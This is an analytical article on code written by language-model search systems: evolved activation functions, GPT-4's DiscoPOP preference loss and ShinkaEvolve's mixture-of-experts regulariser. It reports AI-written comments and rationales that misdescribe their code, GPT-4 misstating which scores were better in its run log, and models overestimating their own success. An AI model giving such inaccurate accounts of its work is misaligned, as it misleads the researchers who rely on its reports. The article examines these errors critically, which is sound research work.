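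The comment on GMTU, or tanh(1.5x) · exp(−0.2x²) + 0.1x, describes a signal in a resonant chamber, with a primary response "followed by a series of decaying echoes". The code contains only the primary response. An echo would appear as another bump further out, but for positive inputs the curve peaks once, at 0.84 near x = 1.03, drops to 0.43 near x = 3.66 and then keeps rising, approaching the line 0.1x. Negative inputs give the same values with the sign reversed. The comment is right that the 0.1x term keeps the function from flattening out completely.

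Turbulent's comment is the most accurate of the four about what the code computes. The model correctly wrote that the ripple depends on the distribution of inputs in the current batch, that it is largest near the batch mean, and that the sine term is zero at zero. The code takes its mean and standard deviation over every value in the layer, across all examples and units, so an input of 1 produces 0.516 if those values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but 0.430 if the mean is 3.

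Batch normalisation also depends on the batch during training, but afterwards it uses stored averages. Turbulent's code stores none, so even a trained network's prediction for one molecule can change with the other molecules in the batch. The comment describes the dependence as a feature without mentioning this consequence. The stated purpose is to keep the flow of information from becoming too "laminar", a metaphor from fluid dynamics that neither the comment nor the code defines in measurable terms.

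### Fourier-Informed Spectral Gating

The late functions have much longer comments, and Fourier-Informed Spectral Gating has two that disagree. This function treats all of a layer's values for one example as a list. A Fourier transform rewrites the list as a sum of waves, from slow ones that change gradually along the list to fast ones that change from one entry to the next. According to the main comment, familiar data should consist mostly of slow waves, and unfamiliar data should add fast ones. The function measures the share of fast waves and, when it is high, supposedly blends the list with a smoothed version, called `neighbors_avg`, to damp them.

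The code flips the phase of the fast waves. It does no smoothing and has no variable called `neighbors_avg`. The Fourier transform represents each wave by a complex number a + bi, whose size gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives its phase, or position along the list. The code replaces a + bi with a − bi, which has the same size and the opposite angle. This reverses the order of the fast part of the list. In a layer with 64 units, numbered from 0, unit 1 receives the fast part of unit 63, and unit 2 receives that of unit 62. The function therefore mixes most units with distant ones, whereas the comment describes an average of neighbours.

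A second comment, next to these lines, describes the flip correctly but adds that it disrupts the waves "without losing energy". The flipped copy does keep the wave's energy, but the output can lose some, because the last line blends the original and the copy in proportions g and 1 − g. This turns a fast wave a + bi into a + (2g − 1)bi. For example, a wave of 3 + 4i has an energy (the square of its size) of 9 + 16 = 25, and so does its flipped copy, 3 − 4i. With g = 0.5, the blend is 3, which has an energy of 9. So the function does damp fast waves, but by an amount that depends on their phase.

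The theory in the main comment has a deeper problem, because the units in an ordinary layer have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their weights leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, but it changes how the layer's values divide into slow and fast waves. In image networks written with JAX, the library used here, the last dimension of the data usually holds the channels, so the waves run across channels rather than across the picture. The code also counts 25 of the 33 frequencies in a 64-unit layer as fast, so if the values vary randomly from unit to unit, about three-quarters of the total falls in the fast band, whether or not the data are familiar. Training could in principle arrange the units in a useful order, but the theory simply assumes that order.

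The function is also only weakly non-linear, a serious flaw in an activation function. For a fixed g, every step from input to output is linear, so the only non-linearity comes from g varying between examples. Multiplying an input by 10 makes the output 10 times as large and leaves g unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. ReLU scales in the same way, but it switches each unit on or off separately, while this function uses a single number for the whole layer. The comment is correct that the code also blocks the gradient through g, so each update is computed as if the layer were linear. This may be one reason the function did badly on photographs.

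Symmetric Phase-Flipped relies on the same assumption about order. It compares each value with the ones before and after it along the last dimension, which its comment describes as a way to detect unnatural textures. In an image network with the usual layout, those neighbours are other channels at the same point in the picture, so the comparison does not directly measure texture.

The explanation of Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion is wrong about one line of code. The function repeatedly applies a version of the logistic map, y → r · y · (1 − y), which is chaotic when r is close to 4, and uses the results to scale the input. According to the code comment, subtracting half of y creates a "strong attractor" at zero for large inputs, meaning a value that nearby values move towards. But r is about 4 for large inputs, so the same step also roughly quadruples a small y. After the subtraction, y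 is still about 3.5 times as large as before, so this line alone can't pull small values to zero. Other lines do shrink the values, and running the code would show how far the output falls.

### Comments that outlived their code

Some of the false comments probably described an earlier version of the code correctly. In the clearest case, Quaternion-Inspired, the opening comments describe a logistic map that controls the size of certain waves and a calculation of one quantity, `Ci`, that uses another, `Cr`. Comments further down explain why a smooth periodic function is better than a chaotic map and why `Ci` should not depend on `Cr`. The code matches these later comments, but the variable that holds the smooth function is still named `y_chaos`.

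According to the comment in the same function, the output tends to x for large positive and negative inputs. This claim is very similar to GELU-Sinc's, but here it is true. Every extra term contains a bell-shaped factor that shrinks faster than any power of x can grow, so the difference between the output and x goes to zero. The label "quaternion-inspired" adds nothing mathematical. Quaternions are four-part numbers with their own multiplication rule, but the code never uses that rule and only adds four weighted terms.

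The description of GMTU's missing echoes may also be left over from an earlier version that had several bumps. The comment mentions "Gaussian components", but the code has only one. It also compares the function with one called GMTLU, which does not appear in the paper.

The editing method makes such leftovers likely. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that in systems like AlphaEvolve, the language model edits a program by returning blocks that each contain a passage to find and the text to replace it with. Everything outside those passages stays the same, including comments on the code that was changed. Deleted code can also return later, so a comment can become false and then true again. In their 121 searches, Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically about five iterations before.

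Human programmers also leave explanations that don't match their code. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) describes how comments become misleading when developers change code without updating them. Language models may do better than people at describing finished code. In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), a classifier judged 15.05 per cent of human-written comments inconsistent with their code, compared with at most 4 per cent for each of six language models. The classifier will have made some mistakes, but the difference is large.

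This suggests an easy remedy would be to delete all the comments after a search and ask a model to describe the final code from scratch. That should remove the logistic map from Quaternion-Inspired's description and the echoes from GMTU's. It might not correct the error in GELU-Sinc's comment, which describes the current formula but gets its limit wrong.

### What a false rationale changes

These searches did not reward accurate comments. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) examined a similar loop in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, using Contexto, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word and learns how each guess ranks by similarity to it. Three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters proposed words, estimated the chance that a proposal would rank in the top 100, and gave a reason for it.

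The estimated chances of success were 4.8 to 9.3 times too high. One model estimated an average chance of 47.7 per cent for its proposals, but only 10 per cent succeeded. Across 1,214 rounds of selection, Pan and colleagues found no sign that the search favoured proposals with more accurate estimates. They also did not detect accuracy passing from one generation to the next.

They also tested whether a rationale influences later proposals. They replayed 754 steps of the search with the parent's rationale left in place, swapped for an unrelated one, replaced with filler, or removed. None of these changes detectably affected the new words or their ranks. If the genuine rationale helped at all, it improved ranks by no more than about 250 places out of nearly 80,000.

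It is unclear how far this applies to AlphaEvolve. In the word game, the models wrote each rationale after the words it explained, so the rationale could not have guided the choice of words. In code, a comment often comes before the lines it describes and may shape them. GELU-Sinc's comment first lists the faults of SiGELU, and the formula that follows does fix the change of sign. So even a partly false rationale may have led the model to a better function.

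A function's test results also stand if its explanation is false. Of the four short functions, Turbulent has the most accurate comment but transferred worst, while GELU-Sinc has a false comment but transferred best. Four functions are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that a comment's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the function is.

A false rationale gives no reason to expect the same result under new conditions. GELU-Sinc's comment implies that it can replace GELU in a network with very large internal values and behave almost identically, but its slope there would vary by a factor of three. Someone who knew only the test scores would have no reason to expect the two functions to behave alike there, so believing the comment is worse than ignoring it.

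A correct explanation of a formula may still explain little of the gain. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points at which a search had found a new best program, and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times at each point. The model almost never reproduced the original program, but the new programs typically reached about 76 per cent of its score. These were mathematical and programming tasks, but if searches for activation functions behave in the same way, many other formulas would have done fairly well, and the details explained in the winning formula's comment may not matter much.

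Before language models wrote such comments, researchers had to run experiments to find out what evolved code did. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), the researchers first simplified the code and looked for sections that turned up in many independent searches. They then removed each section, retuned all the constants and measured the loss in accuracy. If a section seemed to help, they also tested it by adding it to another program, a step known as a "knock-in".

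The same procedure would work for GELU-Sinc, with a tuned GELU as the version without the sine term. The knock-in could add the sine term to Swish, giving (x + sin(πx)/(2π)) · σ(x), which is SinLU with fixed constants. If the term improved both GELU and Swish on new tasks, that would be good evidence that it helps, whatever the reason.

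## A preference-training loss written by GPT-4

In 2024, GPT-4 wrote a loss, later named DiscoPOP, for training language models to favour answers that people prefer. At the start of training, its gradient pushes the model towards the answers people rejected. An error in a loss changes what a model is trained to do, but models trained with DiscoPOP still did about as well as models trained with the standard loss, and sometimes better, so the problem didn't show in their scores.

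### What a preference loss measures

Preference training usually comes after a language model has learned to follow instructions. Each example has a prompt and two answers, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. The standard loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with the reference model, a fixed copy made before this stage.

The comparison uses log-probabilities. A model writes an answer token by token, and the natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. The log-ratio difference is

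ρ = (rise in the chosen answer's log-probability) − (rise in the rejected answer's log-probability),

with both rises measured from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer −100 and the rejected one −98, and the trained model gives them −97 and −99. The rises are 3 and −1, so ρ = 4, and the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Training starts from the reference model, so ρ is exactly 0 for every pair at first.

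The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where β is a positive constant. It equals log 2, or 0.693, at the start and falls towards 0 as ρ grows. Its slope with respect to βρ is −0.5 at the start and negative everywhere, so gradient descent always pushes ρ up. The constant β limits how far the model moves from the reference. When βρ reaches 3, the loss is 0.05 and the pair has little further influence. This happens at ρ = 60 if β is 0.05, and at ρ = 6 if β is 0.5.

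### How GPT-4 searched for a better loss

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write replacements for this formula. The prompt gave it four existing losses as code, with their scores, and fixed β at 0.05. GPT-4 replied with a name, a program and a "thought" explaining its idea. After a quick test that the program ran and returned valid output, the evaluator used the new loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 preference pairs. Each run took about half an hour on eight processors.

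The score came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. GPT-4 received the score and proposed the next loss. After about 100 losses, the researchers selected seven for further tests. DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench, with 7.916 against DPO's 7.888, a lead of four or five points in total over 160 answers. After testing all seven on other tasks, the researchers singled out DiscoPOP for its results there and its unusual properties.

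They also published the log of one run, in which several of GPT-4's written thoughts are wrong about the scores. After a loss with a margin scored 7.71, GPT-4 wrote that this loss had outperformed two earlier ones, which had scored 7.88 and 7.84. It later described a score of 7.74 as slightly better than the baseline's 7.89.

GPT-4 made a more serious mistake in a loss that was meant to use label smoothing, which trains a model towards, for example, 90 per cent confidence instead of 100. Its code averaged a term with a target of 0.9 and a term with a target of 0. This is equivalent to a single target of 0.45, so the loss is lowest at ρ ≈ −4, where the model leans towards the rejected answer. This loss scored 6.425, by far the lowest result in the log. GPT-4 then moved on, concluding that label smoothing might not suit preference training, although its code had not implemented label smoothing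 correctly.

The thoughts may have had little influence on the search. In a smaller trial on image classification, Lu and colleagues ran the search with and without GPT-4's earlier thoughts in the prompt and found that this made little difference to the search.

### The slope at the start of training

With z = βρ, DiscoPOP is

L(z) = (1 − σ(z/τ)) · log(1 + e^−z) + σ(z/τ) · e^−z, where τ = 0.05.

The GPT-4-written loss blends the DPO loss with an exponential loss, e^−z, where z rises as the model favours the chosen answer more. The exponential loss has weight σ(z/τ), which is close to 0 when the model favours the rejected answer and close to 1 when it favours the chosen one.

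Both losses fall as z rises, but their blend does not always do so. At z = 0 the exponential loss is 1 and the DPO loss is 0.693. Raising z slightly lowers both, but it also moves weight from the smaller loss to the larger one, and with τ = 0.05 this happens fast. Writing s for the weight, the product rule gives

L′(z) = (s(1 − s)/τ) · (e^−z − log(1 + e^−z)) − (1 − s)/(1 + e^z) − s · e^−z.

At z = 0, s is 1/2, so the slope is

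(1 − log 2)/(4τ) − 1/4 − 1/2 = 1.534 − 0.75 ≈ +0.78.

The slope is positive, so gradient descent lowers ρ and makes the rejected answer relatively more likely. Because every pair starts at ρ = 0, the first gradient is DPO's multiplied by −1.57. Calculating the loss with β = 0.05 confirms the direction, giving 0.847 at ρ = 0, 0.861 at ρ = 0.4 and 0.830 at ρ = −0.4.

The starting slope has the correct sign only if τ exceeds (1 − log 2)/3, or about 0.102. A slight dip remains to the left of the start until τ reaches about 0.11.

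At β = 0.05, the curve has a dip (a local minimum) of 0.786 at ρ ≈ −2.37 and a hump (a local maximum) of 0.878 at ρ ≈ 1.44, then falls towards 0. For a pair in the dip, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are about 11 times lower than at the start of training. To get a lower loss than it has in the dip, the pair would have to pass the hump and reach ρ ≈ 4.8.

Lu and colleagues describe the loss as partly non-convex, meaning that its curve bends downward in places. They also report "negative gradients" at ρ = 0, which they call surprising. The ordinary slope there is positive, and a negative slope would not be unusual, since DPO has one too. They probably mean the slope with its sign reversed, which is the direction in which gradient descent moves ρ.

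The paper's appendix gives the same positions for the dip and the hump but labels them as values of βρ, when they are values of ρ at β = 0.05. Putting βρ = −2.3714 into the formula gives a loss of 2.46, not the 0.786 the paper reports.

### The printed formulas and the code

The paper prints the DiscoPOP formula several times, with two sign errors. The first version in its analysis has σ − 1 where it should have 1 − σ, and the next line corrects this. A programmer who used the first version would get a loss that falls without limit as the model favours the rejected answer. In the appendix, the exponential term becomes e^(βρ) instead of e^(−βρ), which would heavily penalise a model for favouring the chosen answer. GPT-4's code contains neither error. With shorter variable names, it is:

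```
weight = sigmoid(rho)
loss = (1 - weight) * -logsigmoid(beta * rho) + weight * exp(-beta * rho)
```

The code computes the weight as σ(ρ), with no β or τ, while the formula has σ(βρ/τ). The two match when β = τ = 0.05, and β had that value throughout the search. For any other β, the code and the formula define different losses.

The researchers changed the weight deliberately. They wanted β to keep its usual role and were concerned that a loss whose shape depended on β might fail to converge or might collapse. Their version has the same shape in z for every β, but that shape includes the reversed slope. At ρ = 0, its slope with respect to ρ is 0.78β, which is always positive. In GPT-4's code that slope is 0.077 − 0.75β, which is positive only when β is below 0.102, so the original code has the reversed slope only at low β.

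One comment in GPT-4's code is also slightly wrong. It describes the weight as depending on the "magnitudes" of the log ratios, but σ(ρ) also depends on the sign. For example, σ(ρ) is 0.99 at ρ = 5 and 0.01 at ρ = −5.

Some of the other selected losses are named partly after terms that have practically no effect. The code for the Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss (DBAQL), which had the top MT-Bench score at 7.978, calculates a "moving quantile" but never uses it. The Adaptive Quantile Loss does use a moving quantile, but the value always stays between 0.495 and 0.505, which changes the weight by less than 0.0001. The quantile also does not move from one step to the next, because the code recalculates it each time from a fixed 0.5.

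The Policy Focused Loss has the opposite problem, because GPT-4 left out β. The paper's main list of formulas shows βρ in this loss, so at β = 0.05 a reader who implemented that formula would use values 20 times smaller than those in the search. The appendix explains the omission and gives a matching formula.

### Test scores

The researchers compared the losses on two further tasks judged by GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of another model. Its length-controlled score adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. For the other task, TL;DR, the researchers trained models on about 8,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and compared the models' summaries with ones that people had preferred. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors where they are large enough to show. PADLL and CELL are two more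 of the seven selected losses.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | Same, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, against the starting model, length-controlled | TL;DR, against human summaries, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 82.82 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | not tested |
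| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 65.18 ± 0.32 | 81.88 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 64.14 ± 0.28 | 76.13 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 57.48 ± 0.34 | 73.72 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 54.40 ± 0.38 | 78.68 |

DiscoPOP leads DPO by 1.98 points when both are compared with GPT-4. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain it. DiscoPOP's lead when both are compared with the starting model looks much more reliable, at 1.84 points with a standard error of about 0.44.

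But these errors cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. The first two rows of the table, both DPO models, give an idea of that variation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, had already released the official model, and the researchers trained the other themselves with the same loss and recipe. On the measure where DiscoPOP leads by 1.84 points, these two DPO models differ by 3.46. On the length-controlled comparison with GPT-4, the official DPO model practically ties with DiscoPOP.

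The MT-Bench scores are also inconclusive. The two DPO models' scores differ by 0.078, which very roughly suggests a standard deviation of 0.055 between runs. DBAQL beat the researchers' DPO run by 0.09, but it was the best of about 100 losses, and choosing the top scorer from that many could produce such a lead by chance. DBAQL then did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval and on most of the TL;DR measures.

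DPO is slightly ahead of DiscoPOP on three of the four TL;DR measures, including the length-controlled comparison with human summaries. DiscoPOP leads only on the length-controlled comparison with the starting model, by 55.10 to 54.64.

The AlpacaEval results are also a limited test of transfer, because the models were trained on the same preference pairs as in the search and a GPT-4 model was again the judge. A loss that produced a style that GPT-4 rates highly would do well on both benchmarks. The results suggest that DiscoPOP is competitive with DPO, but they are too uncertain to show that it is better.

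### Changing β on film reviews

For the third task, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They used their rewritten formula and tried nine values of β from 0.01 to 5. The table shows some of these values and the starting slope with respect to ρ for each. A positive slope pushes the model towards the rejected answer.

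| β | Dip and hump (ρ) | Starting slope, rewritten formula | Starting slope, GPT-4's code | Result with the rewritten formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 and 7.2 | +0.008 | +0.069 | stuck on mostly negative reviews |
| 0.05 | −2.4 and 1.4 | +0.039 | +0.039 | higher reward than DPO |
| 0.1 | −1.2 and 0.7 | +0.078 | +0.002 | higher reward than DPO |
| 1 | −0.12 and 0.07 | +0.78 | −0.67 | generally higher reward than DPO |
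| 2.5 | −0.05 and 0.03 | +1.96 | −1.80 | collapsed |

At β between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP earned higher rewards than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. This is the best evidence for DiscoPOP, because the classifier played no part in the search. But the researchers averaged over ten rounds of text generation from each trained model, so the results don't show how much they would change if the models were trained again.

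At β = 0.01, the average reward was only about 0.15. The researchers suggest that the model was stuck in the dip, and the formula fits this explanation well. The dip is at ρ ≈ −11.9, where the odds of the chosen answer have fallen by a factor of about 140,000. A pair starting from ρ = 0 has to reach 7.2 to escape. GPT-4's original code has a narrower trap at this β, from about −4.1 to 3.4, which is about as wide as the rewritten formula's trap at β = 0.025, where training converged. The original code might therefore have worked at β = 0.01, but the researchers did not test it in this experiment.

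At β = 2.5 and above, the loss rose sharply and the model then produced invalid numbers. The researchers suggest that the gradient may have been too large in the non-convex part. The formula gives little support for this explanation, because the slope with respect to z stays between −1 and about 0.82, and DPO's slope also approaches −1.

Numerical overflow is another possible cause of the collapse. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, e^−z becomes infinite when z is below about −88.7, which at β = 2.5 happens for any pair with ρ below about −35. The weight σ(z/τ) has already rounded to 0 at that point, and a computer treats 0 × infinity as an invalid number. The program therefore fails even though the exact value of the exponential term is close to 0. DPO's usual code avoids this problem by calculating the logarithm in a single, stable step. Recording the lowest ρ in each batch would show whether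 overflow caused the collapse.

### How training gets past the hump

A loss that starts in the wrong direction can still work if most pairs soon leave the region where the slope is reversed. At β = 0.05, this region is less than 4 units wide. Because ρ sums changes over every token in two answers, it can easily differ by several units between pairs. The pairs also share the same weights, so an update for one pair changes ρ for the others.

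Once some pairs pass the hump, the loss pushes them further in the correct direction, up to 1.7 times as hard as DPO would. This probably moves other pairs in that direction too. The label-smoothing loss had no similar effect, because its value keeps rising to the right of its minimum.

The film-review data fit this account. All training pairs start at ρ = 0, between the dip and the hump. Lu and colleagues found 1.35 per cent of pairs in that region, 92.43 per cent beyond the hump and 6.22 per cent below the dip, so nearly all had moved out. Recording ρ for every pair during the first few dozen updates would show how they moved.

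DiscoPOP probably leaves some pairs on the wrong side of ρ = 0. Of four losses the researchers plotted during the main training runs, it had the lowest accuracy (the share of pairs with ρ above 0), but it scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench. So MT-Bench doesn't closely track how well a model has learned the preferences in its training data, which helps explain how a flawed loss could score well.

### Whether the reversed slope helps

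The researchers suggest that the unusual shape might help by introducing a curriculum, in which a model learns some examples before others, or by adding randomness to training. They did not test either idea.

The researchers did examine a third idea, that the dip catches pairs with unreliable labels. The film-review data include a sentiment score for each answer, and a small gap between the two scores means the pair is hard to rank. Pairs between the dip and the hump had an average gap of 0.98, compared with 3.86 for all pairs, which the researchers took as support for this idea.

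An error in the paper's table weakens the case. The table lists an average gap of 4.09 for pairs below the dip and 1.14 for pairs beyond the hump. With the stated shares of pairs, these figures would give an overall average of 1.32, not 3.86. Swapping them gives exactly 3.86, so the pairs below the dip must average 1.14. Hard pairs are therefore almost as typical of the whole region below the dip as of the space between the dip and the hump. DPO would probably also leave hard pairs near ρ = 0, since little in the training would move them far. Counting such pairs after a DPO run would have provided the missing comparison.

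The paper's closest thing to an ablation is CELL, which gives the same two losses fixed, equal weights. It did much worse than DiscoPOP on AlpacaEval, so the changing weight may matter. But CELL also applies the exponential loss to pairs that the model gets badly wrong. At z = −2, its slope is −4.1, while DiscoPOP's and DPO's are both about −0.9. CELL's poor results could come from this steeper slope rather than from lacking DiscoPOP's dip.

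PADLL's results suggest that a loss can do well without reversing the gradient. PADLL is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9 when ρ is 0 or more and by 0.45 when ρ is negative. No gradient flows through the switch between the two factors, so PADLL always pushes the model towards the chosen answer. Its AlpacaEval results are about as good as DiscoPOP's, but its length-controlled results on TL;DR against human summaries are clearly worse.

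A small change to DiscoPOP's code would allow a direct test of whether the reversed slope helps, hurts or makes no difference. Training libraries can treat a number as a constant when calculating gradients. Treating the weight σ(z/τ) this way would leave the loss unchanged at every ρ, but the gradient would always point towards the chosen answer, with a starting slope of −0.75. The test would compare several runs of this version with several of the original, using different seeds.

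### Later research and use

Later work suggests a possible reason for DiscoPOP's results that doesn't involve the dip. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used a numerical search, without a language model, to find preference losses for a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk on three legs. They could measure the true reward directly in this task. The losses they found kept pushing strongly after the model favoured the chosen behaviour. Even a very simple loss whose push never weakens scored 3,774 ± 102, compared with 3,528 ± 58 for DPO. DiscoPOP does this to a lesser degree, pushing harder than DPO beyond the hump.

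The lesson only partly carried over to language models. Some of the losses from the robot search did poorly there, and Alfano and colleagues suspect that these losses pushed the models too far. A new loss they designed by hand from the same idea won 35.4 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, against 30.7 for DPO, but after adjustment for response length, DPO led by 31.0 per cent to 29.1. The test used the same Gemma base model and preference data as the DiscoPOP search but did not include DiscoPOP, although Jakob Foerster worked on both papers.

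Independent tests of DiscoPOP are hard to find, but the loss is easy to use. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists it as one of 15 loss options in the TRL training library, with ordinary DPO as the default. Cerebras, a chip company, based its loss code on TRL's but offers only four losses, which don't include DiscoPOP.

The TRL documentation repeats the claim that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on all three further tasks, but DPO was slightly ahead on one of them, TL;DR. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, announced DiscoPOP as state of the art. It mentioned that the loss was non-convex, but not that it starts in the wrong direction or fails at some values of β. The company still calls DiscoPOP state of the art on a later page, *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*.

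TRL sets β to 0.1 and τ to 0.05 by default. The separate τ setting suggests that the library uses the rewritten formula, in which case the starting slope is +0.078, twice as steep as during the search. With GPT-4's original code, the starting slope at this β would be almost zero. According to the documentation, the paper recommends τ = 0.05, but the researchers chose that value only to match the β in their search, and they report no tests of other values. Users can remove the reversed slope by raising τ. At τ = 0.2, for example, the slope with respect to z is −0.37 at the start and negative everywhere else.

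## An evolved regulariser for mixture-of-experts models

ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in September 2025, is an open-source search system in the style of AlphaEvolve. It produced a regulariser for mixture-of-experts models, which split their work among many small sub-networks. The regulariser is meant to push tokens towards sub-networks that receive almost none. The published code can't do this directly, because it identifies those sub-networks by counting their tokens, and no gradient passes through the count. It still pushes tokens indirectly, but this push is usually over a thousand times weaker than the one from the standard loss, so the modest gain that Sakana AI reports may well be chance.

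### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of a network with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small classifier called the router scores every expert for the token, and the layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the K experts with the highest scores. The weights come from applying a softmax to those K scores, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. With K = 2 and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two are not run.

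Routers tend to overuse some experts because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training, becomes more useful and is then sent still more tokens. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) models this loop with two experts and three parameters: the strength a with which use reinforces an expert, the rate γ at which that reinforcement fades, and the softmax temperature T, which spreads choices more evenly when it is high. Equal use is stable while a is below 2γT. Above that threshold, a small initial difference grows into a lasting imbalance. In a digit-recognition test with a built-in bias towards one expert, a stronger balancing penalty reduced the imbalance, and accuracy recovered on average.

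The usual penalty, from *Switch Transformers*, is N times the sum of f_i·P_i over a layer's N experts, where f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives and P_i is its average router probability. The penalty's slope with respect to P_i is N·f_i. A program averages the penalty over the layers and multiplies it by a small coefficient λ.

There are two ways to calculate f when each token goes to eight experts. Dividing an expert's tokens by the number of tokens gives shares that sum to 8, and a perfectly even layer then has a penalty of 8. Dividing by the number of assignments gives shares that sum to 1, and the same layer has a penalty of 1.

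*OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open language model, compares training with and without this penalty and finds lower training and validation losses with it after only a few billion tokens. The report also calls removing the penalty an important goal, because the penalty forces the model to use all experts about equally. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) argues that the penalty adds gradients that can harm performance on the model's main task. So a penalty that acts only on badly neglected experts would be useful.

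### The search and the reported gain

In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026) gave the system the standard penalty as its starting program. Three language models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, proposed changes. The evaluator used each proposal to train a model with 556 million parameters on 2.1 billion tokens of web text. Every layer had 64 experts, with eight active for each token, so the model used only 82 million parameters per token.

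The score gave equal weight to two quantities. One was the cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token, averaged over roughly the last ten of 2,000 training steps. The other was the fraction of assignments that would have to move to another expert to make the load even. Lowering this fraction by one percentage point therefore counted as much as lowering the cross-entropy by 0.01.

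The search ran for 30 iterations according to the text, but the table of settings lists 20 generations. Even with only 30 proposals, luck could inflate the best score. If all the proposals were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level.

The winning program keeps the standard penalty and adds a term:

(0.1/L) · Σ s(P) · Σ max(0, τ − f_i).

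The first sum runs over the L layers and the second over the experts in a layer. The floor τ is 0.064/N, and s(P) is 0.5 + (1 − H(P)/log N), where H(P) is the entropy of the average probabilities. Each expert below the floor adds its shortfall to the penalty, and s(P) makes the penalty larger when the router concentrates on few experts.

For the transfer test, Lange and colleagues trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on just under 30 billion tokens, using regularisation strengths λ of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They compared the new loss with the standard penalty on perplexity, another measure of text prediction, and on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They report that the new loss had a consistent advantage, which grew with λ.

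Sakana AI's announcement, *ShinkaEvolve*, reports a 1.73 per cent gain in average task performance and 5.81 per cent less inefficient routing, but doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If the models answered about half the questions correctly, a relative gain of 1.73 per cent would be about 0.9 points. The benchmarks had up to about 1,000 questions each, so the choice of questions alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of about 0.8 points. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because both models answered the same questions.

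Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty, and Lange and colleagues mention no seeds or repeated runs for this experiment. An advantage at each of three regularisation strengths is some evidence, but it would occur one time in eight if each comparison were a fair coin toss.

The large model had the same number of experts as the small one (64), the same number active and the same source of training text. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the two designs were quite similar and that the training budget was limited. Because the number of experts was the same, the test provides no evidence about how the floor should change with N.

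### What the code measures

The paper's appendix lists the winning function. With shorter names, and for a single layer with 64 experts, the new part is:

```
share = counts / counts.sum()
shortfall = relu(0.01 - share).sum()
scale = 1.5 - entropy(avg_prob) / log(64)
loss = standard + 0.1 * shortfall * scale
```

The counts come from the list of experts the router selected for each token. They are hard counts, so no gradient passes back through `share` or `shortfall`. A comment in the original code describes the term as a soft penalty on underused experts that encourages each one to reach a minimum level of use. The penalty falls when an underused expert gains tokens, but the gradient contains no information about how to make that happen.

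The floor also differs between the code listing and the printed formula. For 64 experts, the code's 0.01 × (64/N) gives 0.01, whereas the formula's 0.064/N gives 0.001. The paper defines f as an expert's tokens divided by all tokens in the layer, so the shares sum to 8. The code uses that definition in the standard penalty but rescales the shares to sum to 1 before comparing them with the floor.

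| With 64 experts, 8 active | Printed formula | Listing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share, as used in the new term | 0.125 | 0.0156 |
| Floor τ | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Floor as a percentage of an equal share | 0.8% | 64% |

A term implemented from the paper's text would switch on only for experts that get almost no tokens, while the term in the code listing also switches on for an expert that gets half its fair share. The models were presumably trained with the listed code, since the search produced code and people wrote the formula from it.

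A smaller slip is that the appendix defines P as a ratio of sums of h, the symbol it also uses for the router's raw scores. Raw scores can be negative, so the ratio would not be a probability. The code avoids this by averaging the probabilities.

### A push through entropy

The factor s(P) does carry a gradient, because it depends on the router's probabilities. It is 0.5 when the average probabilities are all equal and approaches 1.5 when one expert has nearly all the probability. Writing D for the total shortfall in a layer, the new term for that layer is

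0.1 · D · (1.5 − H(P)/log N).

Training treats D as a constant. Since H(P) is −Σ P_i · log P_i, the slope with respect to P_i is

0.1 · D · (1 + log P_i) / log N.

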